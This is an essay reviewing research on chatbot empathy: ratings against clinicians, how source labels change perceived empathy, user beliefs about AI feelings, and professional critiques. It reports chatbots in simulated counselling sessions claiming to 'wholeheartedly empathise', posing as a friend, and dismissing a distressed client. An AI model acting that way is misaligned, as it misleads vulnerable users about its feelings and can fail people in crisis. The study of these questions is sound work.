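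Imagining an illness is very different from having one. A healthy volunteer reading about a lump isn't waiting for a biopsy and has time to appreciate a well-written paragraph. A frightened patient may value the same paragraph more, or may skim it to find out whether to go to hospital.

### Fifteen comparisons together

Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies that used questions from real patients to compare chatbots based on large language models with human health workers on some measure of empathy. They found 15, published in 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot did significantly better than the health workers.

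Because the studies used different scales, Howcroft and colleagues converted each result to a standardised mean difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. They could do this for 13 studies, all using ChatGPT. The pooled difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. They describe this as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that a reply from ChatGPT would seem more empathetic than one from a human practitioner.

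The studies combined into the single figure of 0.87 disagreed widely. I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that comes from real differences instead of chance, was 97%. Results ranged from ChatGPT beating patient relations officers at answering complaints by 2.08 to dermatologists beating ChatGPT by 0.99. The Reddit study, at 1.91, was among the most favourable to the chatbot. With results this scattered, 0.87 is a poor guide to what any particular clinic should expect.

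Howcroft and colleagues also judged nine of the 15 studies to have a moderate risk of bias and the other six a serious one. All but one of the studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. The exception used the CARE scale, an established questionnaire in which people rate a consultation on ten items, and found an advantage of only 0.15 for ChatGPT over neurologists. It is a concern that the best instrument showed the smallest advantage for the chatbot, but that study used only four common patient emails, too few to support a strong conclusion.

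Only two of the 15 studies involved clinicians who were answering their own patients and could consult the patients' records. In one, ChatGPT's draft replies to internal medicine patients did better than the staff's by 0.48. In the other, the dermatology study, the dermatologists did better by 0.99. These two studies are the closest to ordinary care, but their results conflict, and two studies can't show much.

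One of the studies was a randomised trial in a hospital's outpatient reception, with 2,164 live queries. Software transcribed patients' speech, and a version of GPT-3.5 composed answers that were played back as audio, with a human expert able to block unsafe ones. Nurses working without the system handled the other patients. The supervised system's replies got higher empathy scores, but observers assigned those scores from transcripts, so even in this live trial the comparison was not based on how the patients had felt.

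Howcroft and colleagues recommend that future studies ask patients directly. They also conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to do harm through a lack of empathy, but that does not follow from their evidence. Patients may be harmed by feeling that nobody cares about them, and observers' scores for a text do not show whether its recipient felt that way.

In some studies, patients were the judges. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In most of them the models did as well as physicians or better, while one found no significant difference. The review describes a study by Armbruster and colleagues in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions from other patients, without knowing who had written the answers. They gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy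 and the physicians 2.70.

### Crisis volunteers and advice from strangers

Physicians answering medical questions have other things to do besides comfort people, so it is useful to compare chatbots with people who are trying to be comforting. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments that did this, with 556 participants in all. Inzlicht has also praised empathic AI. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. They chose the better reply and rated how compassionate each was.

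The human writers in the first experiment were ordinary people, but seven judges had picked the five most compassionate from a group of ten, while the researchers did not select among GPT-4's replies. Participants who did not know who wrote each reply still rated GPT-4 as more compassionate, 4.08 against 3.50 out of 5. The gap was wider for bad experiences, which are what sympathetic phrases respond to, than for good ones.

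In the third experiment, the human writers were trained volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which run telephone helplines. Participants who did not know who had written the replies again preferred GPT-4's, choosing them about 74% of the time. The volunteers did no better than the selected laypeople, which makes the task seem an odd test of their expertise. On the telephone, crisis volunteers listen, ask questions, wait, and notice changes in the caller's voice, but in the experiment they had to write one paragraph in response to one paragraph about a stranger.

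Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured the different kinds of empathy separately. They used 100 texts advising a friend who was facing a possible breakup, 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4. All the writers, including GPT-4, had been told to sound human, and the researchers chose from a larger collection the 50 texts in each group that earlier readers had found most human. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, people rated how far they agreed with statements about each text's author.

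Participants rated cognitive empathy by the statement that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", and motivational empathy by the statement that the author seems motivated to engage empathetically. GPT-4's texts scored higher on both in both experiments. Among participants in the first experiment who received no information about the author, the averages were 4.11 against 3.58 for cognitive empathy and 4.27 against 3.95 for motivational empathy. The statement for emotional (affective) empathy was that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee", and scores on it did not differ significantly in either experiment.

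This last result does not seem to fit the argument of Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather that machines cannot have emotional empathy, although Festor and colleagues think it does. The participants judged how an author seemed, and the people who wrote advice seemed no more emotionally empathetic than GPT-4 did. If such a score measured the ability to share feelings, the people would have failed too. The statement also mixes emotions with situations, so an author who mentions their own breakup could score well. GPT-4 has never had a breakup, and a text falsely implying that it had would have raised its score.

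The participants were also presumably not in a crisis such as a breakup, though nobody checked. Festor and colleagues note that people in acute need of empathy, for example in palliative care, might respond differently.

### Why a crowd's average does well

Mark Thornton's comparison between a model's condolences and guesses at an animal's weight could also explain these results. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and three people guess 1,000, 1,160 and 1,410. They are wrong by 200, 40 and 210 pounds, but their average guess, 1,190, is wrong by only 10 because the high guess offsets the low ones. Most individual guesses will be further off than the average, even though the average contains no information beyond theirs.

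People who reply to a stranger's bad news also make different mistakes. One is too brisk, another gushes, and a third starts talking about her own divorce. A model blends many such replies, so these faults largely cancel out, but researchers compare its reply with one person's, which still has its faults. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton presents this as a more mundane and less dehumanising explanation than AI being better than humans at providing empathy. If he is right, the physicians on Reddit were rated less empathetic than a blend of replies from a very large number of people, probably including some physicians.

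There is some evidence that models blend what people usually write. If they do, their replies should resemble one another, and Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues found them formulaic in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). Blending would also explain why GPT-4's unselected replies could beat those of selected human writers, since a blend is seldom very bad.

The comparison with guessing an ox's weight is limited, because a condolence has no single correct wording for the errors to cancel around. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that nearly everybody makes. And a chatbot is more than a blend, because developers have adjusted it towards replies that people prefer, so a study that asks people which reply they prefer tests something close to what its training rewarded. Physicians have had no comparable training in pleasing readers of short texts, and on Reddit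 they were also in a hurry. The gap in ratings could come from the blending, the training and the hurry together.

Thornton's explanation could be tested separately by having several people answer the same message and an editor combine the best of their replies. If he is right, the combined reply should do much better against a chatbot than any of the individual replies.

Blending can also remove the best part of a reply. Ruben and colleagues print an exchange with a frightened 28-year-old who might have a narrowing of the aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. Both the physician and the chatbot began by saying they were sorry. The chatbot then explained that the outlook depends on many factors and suggested that a mental health professional might help with the anxiety. The physician explained that the average came from people who never get treated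 and added, "YOU are not a statistic," which answered this patient's particular fear. Someone who had known the late father of the man with the phone contract could similarly mention how much the father had hated being kept on hold. Strangers who rate replies would find it hard to notice that such a remark is missing.

### What a score for empathy is a score of

Studies of chatbots give good evidence that current models can write short texts that strangers find understanding, validating and kind, often more so than texts people write under the same conditions. This is useful to know for a hospital that wants help drafting letters. But the ratings don't show whether the writer felt any sympathy. Similarly, judges who agreed on the most touching of a hundred sympathy cards would learn something about the cards, and perhaps about what people like to hear, but not whether any sender was sorry.

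The studies hid who wrote each reply so that judges would respond only to the words, which means the ratings can't show whether the writer felt anything. If the physician and the chatbot had both replied "I'm sorry to hear that", the judges would have had no reason to score the two replies differently, even if the physician was sorry and the chatbot felt nothing.

The scores also don't show whether the phrases deceive anyone. A judge may give a reply 5 for empathy because she believes its author cared or because she recognises kind wording. The results fit all three views of sympathetic phrases. Critics can say that a more convincing imitation of concern will mislead more people. Defenders can say that words the judges liked this much probably comfort some of the people who receive them. Those who see the phrases as politeness can say that the chatbot was more polite, and "bedside manner"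 was part of what Ayers and colleagues asked about.

People can also rate a text highly without wanting its author's company. In the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry report that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI's words as more empathetic and may have to wait for a human's. The ratings of the words don't capture what makes people willing to wait.

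### A trial that would show whether patients are better off

Ayers and colleagues called for randomised trials that would follow outcomes for patients and staff. They suggested that quick, empathetic answers might lead patients to take their medicine more reliably, miss fewer appointments and make fewer unnecessary visits. None of this can be read off a rating by a third party. A suitable trial would start with patients who send messages to their own clinic and agree beforehand that AI may help with the replies. Each patient would then get one of three kinds of reply, at random:

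- a reply that the clinician writes as usual
- a chatbot's draft without sympathetic phrases, which the clinician checks and corrects
- the same kind of draft with sympathetic phrases, checked and corrected in the same way

If patients who got plain drafts did better than those who got the usual replies, the improvement would come from the drafting, perhaps because the answers were fuller or came sooner. Sympathy itself would be shown to help only if patients who got sympathetic drafts did better still. Most existing studies cannot separate these effects, because the chatbot's replies were at once longer, more thorough and more sympathetic.

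A better study would have the patients rate the replies on a validated scale such as CARE, but its main results should be whether the person with bleach in his eye rinsed it for long enough, whether the patient with the lump made the appointment, and how anxious each of them was a month later. Independent clinicians would also have to check the replies for errors, since missing a heart attack does more harm than a curt tone. The judges in the Reddit study did not assess accuracy separately.

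The number of patients a trial needs depends on the size of the expected effect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference as large as the pooled 0.87 would take only about 21 patients in each group, but detecting the 0.15 from the study with the validated scale would take about 700. Nine of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed had no advance calculation of how many cases they needed. If one doctor sends all three kinds of reply, she may start using the chatbot's phrases in her own messages, which would shrink the difference. Randomising whole clinics, each to one kind of reply, avoids this but takes many more patients.

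Patients in such a trial should be told when a chatbot has helped write to them. Ruben and colleagues call this an ethical imperative, even though their results suggest that it makes replies seem less empathetic. It would also make the trial more realistic, since a benefit that disappears on disclosure is of little use to a clinic that tells its patients about the chatbot. The researchers would also need to ask patients whether they thought anyone had actually been sorry for them, and check whether those who benefited were mostly those who said yes. If so, the sympathetic phrases would work like a secret placebo, and Thornton's ethical objection would apply to them.

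## What people believe about the feeling behind the words

A man whose father has died reads "I'm sorry to hear that" and may believe that a human wrote it, that its writer feels something, or that someone cares about him. If his sister wrote it, all three are probably true, and he has no reason to distinguish them. In other cases, a reader may believe some of these things but not others. A clerk who pastes in a standard reply is human but may not care. A user may think that ChatGPT has feelings of some sort but doubt that any of them are about his father. A manager who does care about a grieving employee may still ask a chatbot to write the card.

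The charge that chatbots' sympathetic phrases mislead is mostly about feeling and care, but most experiments have varied only who people believe wrote a message. Researchers do this with a source label, which tells participants, truthfully or not, whether the writer was a human or an AI. These experiments show what a message loses when its reader no longer thinks a person sent it, so they bear on feeling and care only indirectly.

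### Who wrote the message

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers varied whether they were labelled as coming from a human or an AI. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience to a partner they were told was either an AI or another participant. They waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote a reply, then rated it. Those who thought a human had answered found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

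In that first study, people who saw the human label rated empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher on average than the other group. A random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect also appeared with replies of different lengths, different delays and other language models.

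*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) is a student project at Stanford University that repeated the first study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the replies. The gap between the two labels was 0.47 among the 272 people whose answers Zhao analysed. The project was not peer reviewed, and Zhao excluded 66 of the 348 recruits for failing an attention check. Still, it shows that the loss can be modest in absolute terms, because participants rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average under either label.

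Rubin and colleagues also prompted the AI to write replies that each stressed one kind of empathy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies built on cognitive empathy almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them. They rated replies built on affective or motivational empathy higher when they thought the writer was human. Zhao also found a significant gap for sharing feelings and for caring, but not for understanding. If this holds for single sentences, people would rate "That must be very hard" only slightly lower when they thought it came from a machine, with a larger drop for "My heart breaks for you."

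Some of the gap may come from a general distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 350 people per label read medical advice labelled as written by a human, an AI, or a human with an AI. They rated the advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic than the advice labelled as AI. They also rated it 0.28 more reliable, though advice can be reliable without any feeling behind it. In the experiment with therapy transcripts that PsyPost reported, when participants were told the true source, they likewise rated the human transcripts higher on factual correctness and professionalism as well as empathy. But general distrust can't easily explain why Rubin's participants minded the AI label so much less when a reply offered only understanding.

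Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the AI's alone. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, some participants who had been told that a human wrote the reply suspected that an AI had helped, and they rated it as less empathetic. They may have suspected an AI because the reply already seemed cold to them, so the experiment on medical advice, which assigned the labels, is better evidence that believing an AI was involved lowers ratings. Zhao also tested for an effect of suspicion and found no significant one, though with far fewer people.

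Unlike the experiments that put different labels on the same replies, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied the wording as well as the label in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or an AI, under a label that might be true or false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, meaning understood, validated and valued, but an AI label made them feel less heard. A chatbot that is open about being an AI therefore gains from its wording and loses from its label, and the net effect will depend on how well the people it is compared with can write.

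### What people choose when they know

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, truthfully labelled every reply as human or AI. In their first study, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, which resembles the situation of the man with the phone contract, you go to see your father to finally tell him how much you care, and find that he has died in his sleep. For each situation, participants chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", received a reply from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, people described situations from their own lives, and the researchers had replies written specially for them.

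| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online recruits | imagined | undergraduates | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | imagined | undergraduates | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | imagined | crisis responders and writers chosen for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online recruits | their own | online recruits | 58.4% | 0.26 |

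People tend to choose empathy from a human even though they rate the AI's responses higher, which Wenger and his co-authors call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is consistent but small. In the first study, participants chose the human between 11 and 12 times out of 20 on average, compared with 10 by chance, and a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings shrank a good deal when the human writers were better or the troubles were real.

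The result is less paradoxical than the name suggests. A grandmother may prefer a child's clumsy birthday card to a shop-bought one and still admit that the shop-bought one is better made. The ratings are also hard to compare, because in the fourth study people saw an AI's reply only to troubles for which they had chosen an AI, and a human's reply only to troubles for which they had chosen a human. They may have kept the hardest ones for humans. The ratings do show that people who knowingly choose an AI can still feel comforted by its reply.

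People in these studies gave up nothing by choosing a human. Rubin and colleagues instead offered people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and they expected humans to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. People who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious about it. Some participants chose to wait even when the human would only read what they had written and not reply.

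Nautilus reported that 40% of people would wait up to two years for a human's sympathy. That figure needs caution, because few people can know how much they will want a stranger's sympathy in two years for something that happened last week. People's willingness to wait for a human who would read their message but not reply is more interesting. They can't have wanted comforting words, since they would get none, so they must have wanted a person to know what they were going through.

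### Koko and the Vanderbilt email

Koko is an online service where volunteers who are not professionals send messages to people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. The AI drafted replies, which the volunteers could edit or send. Morris said that users rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times halved. But he also said that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt weird and empty.

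The thread gave no figures for that last claim. After critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without consent, Morris replied that the service had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a reaction to disclosure than people often assume. It is still an example of a message worded by a machine and sent by a human. A volunteer who read the draft, thought it right for the person and sent it may have cared a good deal, and a recipient who felt the message was empty may have underestimated how much the volunteer cared.

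In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. An office for equity, diversity and inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the shooting and the need to care for one another, with a note at the end that the text paraphrased ChatGPT. Students objected, the student newspaper, *The Vanderbilt Hustler*, reported the story, and an associate dean apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment.

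The email disclosed its source, so nobody in this case mistook a machine for a human. The complaint was mainly about the staff, not ChatGPT's lack of sorrow about Michigan. The staff could have been sorry, and students had reason to expect that some of them were. One student, whose sister attended Michigan State, objected that the staff could not be bothered to think about the matter themselves. The disclosure damaged the belief that somebody cared, although the staff may have cared and thought that the machine would write better than they could.

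### Whether the machine feels anything

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users in the summer of 2025. All of them had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship and had perceived empathy from one. Almost all (16 to 20, as the researchers use the term) called that empathy a simulation. The charge that sympathetic phrases mislead would be easy to support if many users thought that chatbots had feelings.

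The interviewees defined empathy in their own words, and Cao and colleagues sorted the answers into five components: understanding, resonating (having feelings that match the other person's), caring, expressing and helping. Most interviewees thought a chatbot's empathy lacked resonating and caring, but they still found its understanding, expressions of support and practical help meaningful. One said that chatbots pool the experiences of many people and so cannot be "uniquely empathetic". This is close to Mark Thornton's account of averaging, though the interviewee meant it as a criticism.

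Another interviewee said that with an AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, and that this makes it more comforting. The remark could describe either make-believe or the self-deception that Kaczmarek discusses. It also suggests that what people say about chatbots in an interview may differ from what they half-believe while a chatbot is consoling them.

Although the users did not believe the chatbots felt anything, the chatbots' understanding and helpfulness still led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. A company can therefore profit from expressed empathy even when users know there is no feeling behind it.

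These 21 people don't represent the general public well. Cao and colleagues recruited them through an online research platform and warn that it attracts people who are comfortable with technology. People in larger surveys have been more willing to credit machines with feelings. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that one in five US adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. In a study published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to what extent ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience, and about two thirds allowed at least some possibility that it was.

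The wording of the questions explains some of the difference between a fifth and two thirds. A person who gives ChatGPT a five per cent chance of experience counts among the two thirds, but would probably not say that sentient AI exists. Neither survey asked whether a chatbot feels sorry when it says it does. Someone might think that ChatGPT has some faint experience and still believe that its condolences express no feeling. Both surveys are also old for this field. People now have longer and more personal conversations with much more capable systems, and the share who attribute feelings to them may have risen or fallen.

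### How people judge a machine that shows feelings it lacks

People who know that a machine has no feelings may still think it deceives others by displaying them. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested this with stories based on Danaher's three forms of deception. Each of 498 participants read one story, said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, and rated it.

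| Robot's behaviour | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not sure | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 93 | 38 | 38 | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday home | 117 | 12 | 32 | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complains of soreness to a colleague, though it cannot feel | 92 | 36 | 38 | 60.4 | −39.3 |

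In one story, researchers put a robot to work in a shop to study how staff form relationships. While helping a worker called Anita carry a couch, the robot says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow". Anita worries about it, tells it to stop and finds someone else to help her. Of the 166 people who read the story, 55% called the robot's behaviour deceptive and 22% did not. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about this case than about the other two, because philosophers disagree so much about displays of feeling, but they found no such difference.

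People found the complaint about as deceptive as the lie about the dead husband, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Their explanations suggest why. Many readers of the Alzheimer's story said that the lie prevented harm or spared the woman pain. When Rosero's team asked what could justify the robot's complaint, 44 people mentioned forming bonds with its colleagues, while 38 said that nothing justified it.

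A chatbot's condolence falls between these cases. Like the complaint, it displays a feeling that the machine lacks. Like the lie about the husband, it is meant to spare someone pain, or at least has that effect. It also burdens the listener less than the complaint, which left Anita without a helper. And "I'm sorry to hear that" is a polite formula, unlike "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." The study gives critics good evidence that ordinary people regard a false show of feeling as deceptive, but only weak evidence about how they would judge a sympathetic phrase.

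Responses to the couch story also bear on the philosophers' dispute about whether deception requires someone who intends it. Only 21 readers said that the robot's programmers or makers had also deceived anyone, and three quarters named nobody besides the robot. Evidently, many people will call a machine deceptive without attributing the deception to a person. But 46 readers mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, so this usage is far from universal.

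*Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports on older people who met a real robot that displayed deliberately mild emotions. In interviews, 21% called the robot emotionally deceptive, and all of them scored medium or high on attachment to it. Perhaps the people who had grown fond of the robot had more reason to feel deceived, while those who felt little for it saw a harmless gadget. Participants who met the emotional version also saw the robot as more of a social being than a comparison group did. The researchers had expected this impression to fade over the study, but it did not.

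### Whether somebody cares

The label experiments show that people mind when no human wrote the message, but not why. If Perry is right that genuine empathy is a sign of future closeness and commitment, a condolence is partly evidence of what the recipient can expect from the sender. In *Empathy as a predictive signal*, she argues that this evidence weakens when empathy becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced".

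A hypothetical example can express the proposal in terms of probability. Suppose the bereaved man has a colleague he hardly knows, and he thinks it equally likely that she would or would not help him through the next few months. After a death, 60% of colleagues who would help write a long, thoughtful letter, but only 10% of those who would not help do so. If he gets such a letter, the chance that she would help rises from 50% to about 86%, because six out of every seven such letters come from people who would. Now suppose that everyone has a chatbot, and that colleagues who would not help send long letters as often as those who would. Then the chance stays at 50% after he gets a letter, even if it is as beautifully written as before.

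The invented figures also show why editing matters. A letter the colleague wrote with a chatbot's help is still evidence that she cares if she would not have written it without caring, but it is weaker evidence than a letter she struggled over. Perry's starting point is that people devalue replies they believe an AI has edited, and the reaction at Vanderbilt fits this well. Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship, so someone who needs help later has somebody to turn to.

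Economists call a signal costly when it is credible because it would be expensive to fake. Perry (2026) applies this idea to empathy in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*. She reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported.

However, effort is easy to misjudge from a text. *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (2026) estimates the effort behind a message from its emotional richness, its attention to the user's perspective and its references to what the user has disclosed. These are reasonable signs of effort in a human letter, but a chatbot can produce all three in a few seconds. In a chatbot's reply, they measure only how much work the reply would have taken a person.

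In all four of their studies, Wenger and colleagues found that people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the humans', even though the replies were correctly labeled. People also felt more heard when they perceived more effort. These findings support Perry's claim that effort matters but undermine the assumption that people always recognize it correctly. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found the question about an AI's effort odd and answered as if the AI were a person. Another possibility is that they never thought about how little effort the reply took.

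A more basic difficulty for Perry is that the human in most of these experiments was a stranger whom the participant would never meet. Nobody expects a paid recruit who writes one kind paragraph to offer support later. If empathy mattered only as a forecast of such support, people should value his paragraph no more than a chatbot's. Yet people rated a reply higher when it was labeled as human, and some would wait just for a stranger to read their story. Perry could answer that people respond to strangers out of habits they formed with friends and relatives. In that case the label should matter more when the reply seems to come from somebody the recipient will see again. Comparing a stranger's reply with a colleague's, under both labels, would test this.

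Chatbots can also create a sense of closeness without offering any commitment. In an experiment in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants reported feeling closer to an AI when it expressed more affective or more cognitive empathy. Each effect was about a third as large as the effect of a generally warm manner. Feeling close to an AI during an experiment is very different from relying on it a year later. But if Perry is right about what expressed empathy normally does, participants were responding to a signal that doesn't predict commitment when it comes from a chatbot.

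### What each view gains and loses

The argument that chatbot empathy misleads is strongest when users think a person wrote the words. Rubin's participants got something from the human label that the facts did not justify, and a company that let customers think a member of staff had consoled them would be exploiting the same effect. The argument is weaker when users know they are talking to a chatbot. Cao's interviewees mostly believed, as critics do, that no one shared their feelings or cared about them, so the phrases had not misled them about that. Critics can still point to the minority in the surveys who think AI already feels, and to people who feel increasingly close to a chatbot despite knowing what it is.

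Defenders of chatbot sympathy can point to Wenger's studies, in which people said a reply comforted them even though they knew an AI had written it. Zhao's high scores for replies labeled as AI point the same way. None of these results shows how much comfort the reply added, because the participants had just written about their trouble or pictured it, and the researchers did not compare them with people who got no reply. But many people will give up a prompt, well-written answer for one from a human, so comfort is evidently not all they want.

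The findings fit poorly with the idea that sympathetic phrases are mere politeness. A polite formula such as "Dear Sir" means the same whoever types it, but the label saying who wrote a reply mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. This suggests that readers take such words to express somebody's feelings, and may discount them when they learn that no person wrote them. Make-believe fits the findings better, since a reader can value a fictional friend and still value a real one more. But only one interviewee talked of faking himself into belief, and few of the others described themselves as playing.

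### Whether knowing the source is enough

A phrase works as a claim if reading it makes someone more inclined to believe what it says. "I'm so sorry about your father" would stop working as a claim if readers who knew it came from a chatbot were no more inclined to think that anything was sorry after reading it. The label experiments can't show whether this happens, because Rubin changed the label and measured how empathetic people found the reply, not whether they thought the AI was sorry. Cao asked people what they believed about chatbots in general, after they had used them. The research still lacks a comparison of what people believe after reading replies correctly labelled as AI-written, with and without the sympathetic phrase.

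Researchers could tell all participants that an AI is answering, then give half of them a reply with a sympathetic phrase and half the same reply without it. During the conversation, they could ask whether participants think the chatbot would be disappointed if they never wrote back, or would want to know how the funeral went. They could also ask whether participants still meant to ring anyone that evening. Asking only whether the AI is sorry would not be enough, since most people know the answer expected of them. If the phrase made people expect more of the chatbot in these ways, it would still be working as a claim to feel something, even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

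Some participants could then be reminded that nothing in the system is sorry for them, which is Kant's test of the statue and the painting. If they were still comforted and their expectations matched everyone else's, neither the comfort nor the expectations would seem to depend on a false belief. If the comfort disappeared, it probably depended on one, even among people who had denied holding it. A blunt notice during a conversation about a dead father might also upset people simply because of its timing, so a comparison group would need an equally abrupt message about something else, such as how long the company keeps the chat.

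Researchers should question the same people again after several weeks of use. Nearly all the experiments on labels and choices gave people only one reply to each problem, but a belief that the chatbot cares is more likely to grow over many conversations, as it remembers the name of a user's father and asks how he has been sleeping.

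## People in distress, children and heavy users

The man who asked about his father's phone contract gets one sympathetic phrase and then a list of documents. Someone who writes to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage may get hundreds of such phrases in a year. The people in most trouble therefore see the most of these phrases, and may also be the readiest to take them as real care, because they need it. Children may also take them as real care, because they are still learning which things have feelings.

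One study found that more than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: When lonely hearts turn to AI*. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

### Counsellors who tested chatbot therapists

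The most detailed professional criticism of sympathetic phrases comes from a Brown University study, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). It followed seven volunteers from an online support service for 18 months. The volunteers had training in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and question unhelpful thoughts. They prompted language models to counsel with its methods, tested them by playing the client in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and newer systems have since replaced all of them.

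To avoid exposing real clients to a chatbot that might harm them, the researchers took published transcripts of conversations between clients and human counsellors, gave a model the client's words, and recorded its replies. Three licensed clinical psychologists independently assessed 27 of these simulated sessions for breaches of professional ethics.

Iftikhar and colleagues drew up a list of 15 risks from the volunteers' discussions and the psychologists' assessments. Two come under "deceptive empathy". The first is that the chatbot overuses stock phrases such as "I hear you", "I understand" and "I am so sorry". The second is that it poses as a companion, for instance by talking about itself, to win the client's trust. In one simulated session, a client whose mother had died described burying herself in work to avoid her feelings. The chatbot wrote, "Oh, dear friend. I see you", and claimed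 that it could wholeheartedly empathise. One psychologist thought such attempts at rapport could mislead.

A volunteer pointed out that good therapists also say "I'm sorry to hear that", but that when AI does it, "it feels wrong". Iftikhar and colleagues explain this with the general rule that a model that refers to itself must be deceptive, because it has no self to refer to. By that rule, "I'm sorry to hear that" deceives every user, including one who regards it as a formality. The rule is too broad, because a chatbot that writes "I can't open that file" also refers to itself, and the user learns something true about the file.

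Iftikhar and colleagues did not ask any distressed clients what they believed. The volunteers in their study knew they were testing software, and the clients in the transcripts had been writing to people. Brown University announced in its press release, *New study* (2025), that chatbots create "a false sense of empathy with users", but the evidence is only that counsellors and psychologists expected them to. The researchers acknowledge that they studied practitioners' perceptions, that patients should take part in later work, and that all three psychologists came from one country.

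Still, the clinicians' concern has a sensible basis. Iftikhar and colleagues cite research in which the relationship between patient and therapist predicted progress better than the technique did. If sympathetic phrases help a chatbot build that kind of relationship with a client, the client may also trust its advice. One volunteer said that the model made quite a few mistakes but that he or she knew enough to steer it back. A frightened person with no training may not notice such mistakes.

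In two of the sessions, the damage may have had little to do with the phrase itself. In one, a client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot replied that she had shared a very significant pain. The psychologists objected that the reply had made things worse by reinforcing a belief that they thought a therapist should have questioned. Like "That must be very hard", the most honest of the four openings, the reply makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings.

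In the other session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot said it was really sorry but could not provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist called this "absolutely unethical" because the chatbot had turned away someone already distressed by rejection and had not offered a crisis line. The psychologist also wanted it to do so with empathy and compassion. So the psychologists who reviewed these sessions thought that a machine that claimed to empathise was deceiving people, but they did not simply want colder replies.

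Some distressed people get better while using a chatbot. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or a waiting list. The Therabot group improved more, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. This suggests that people in distress can respond to a chatbot much as they would to someone who cares, and that the response need not harm them. But Therabot's developers built it for treatment and supervised it closely, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when someone in distress turns to a general chatbot. It also can't show how much of the bond came from sympathetic phrases.

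### Children and "pretend empathy"

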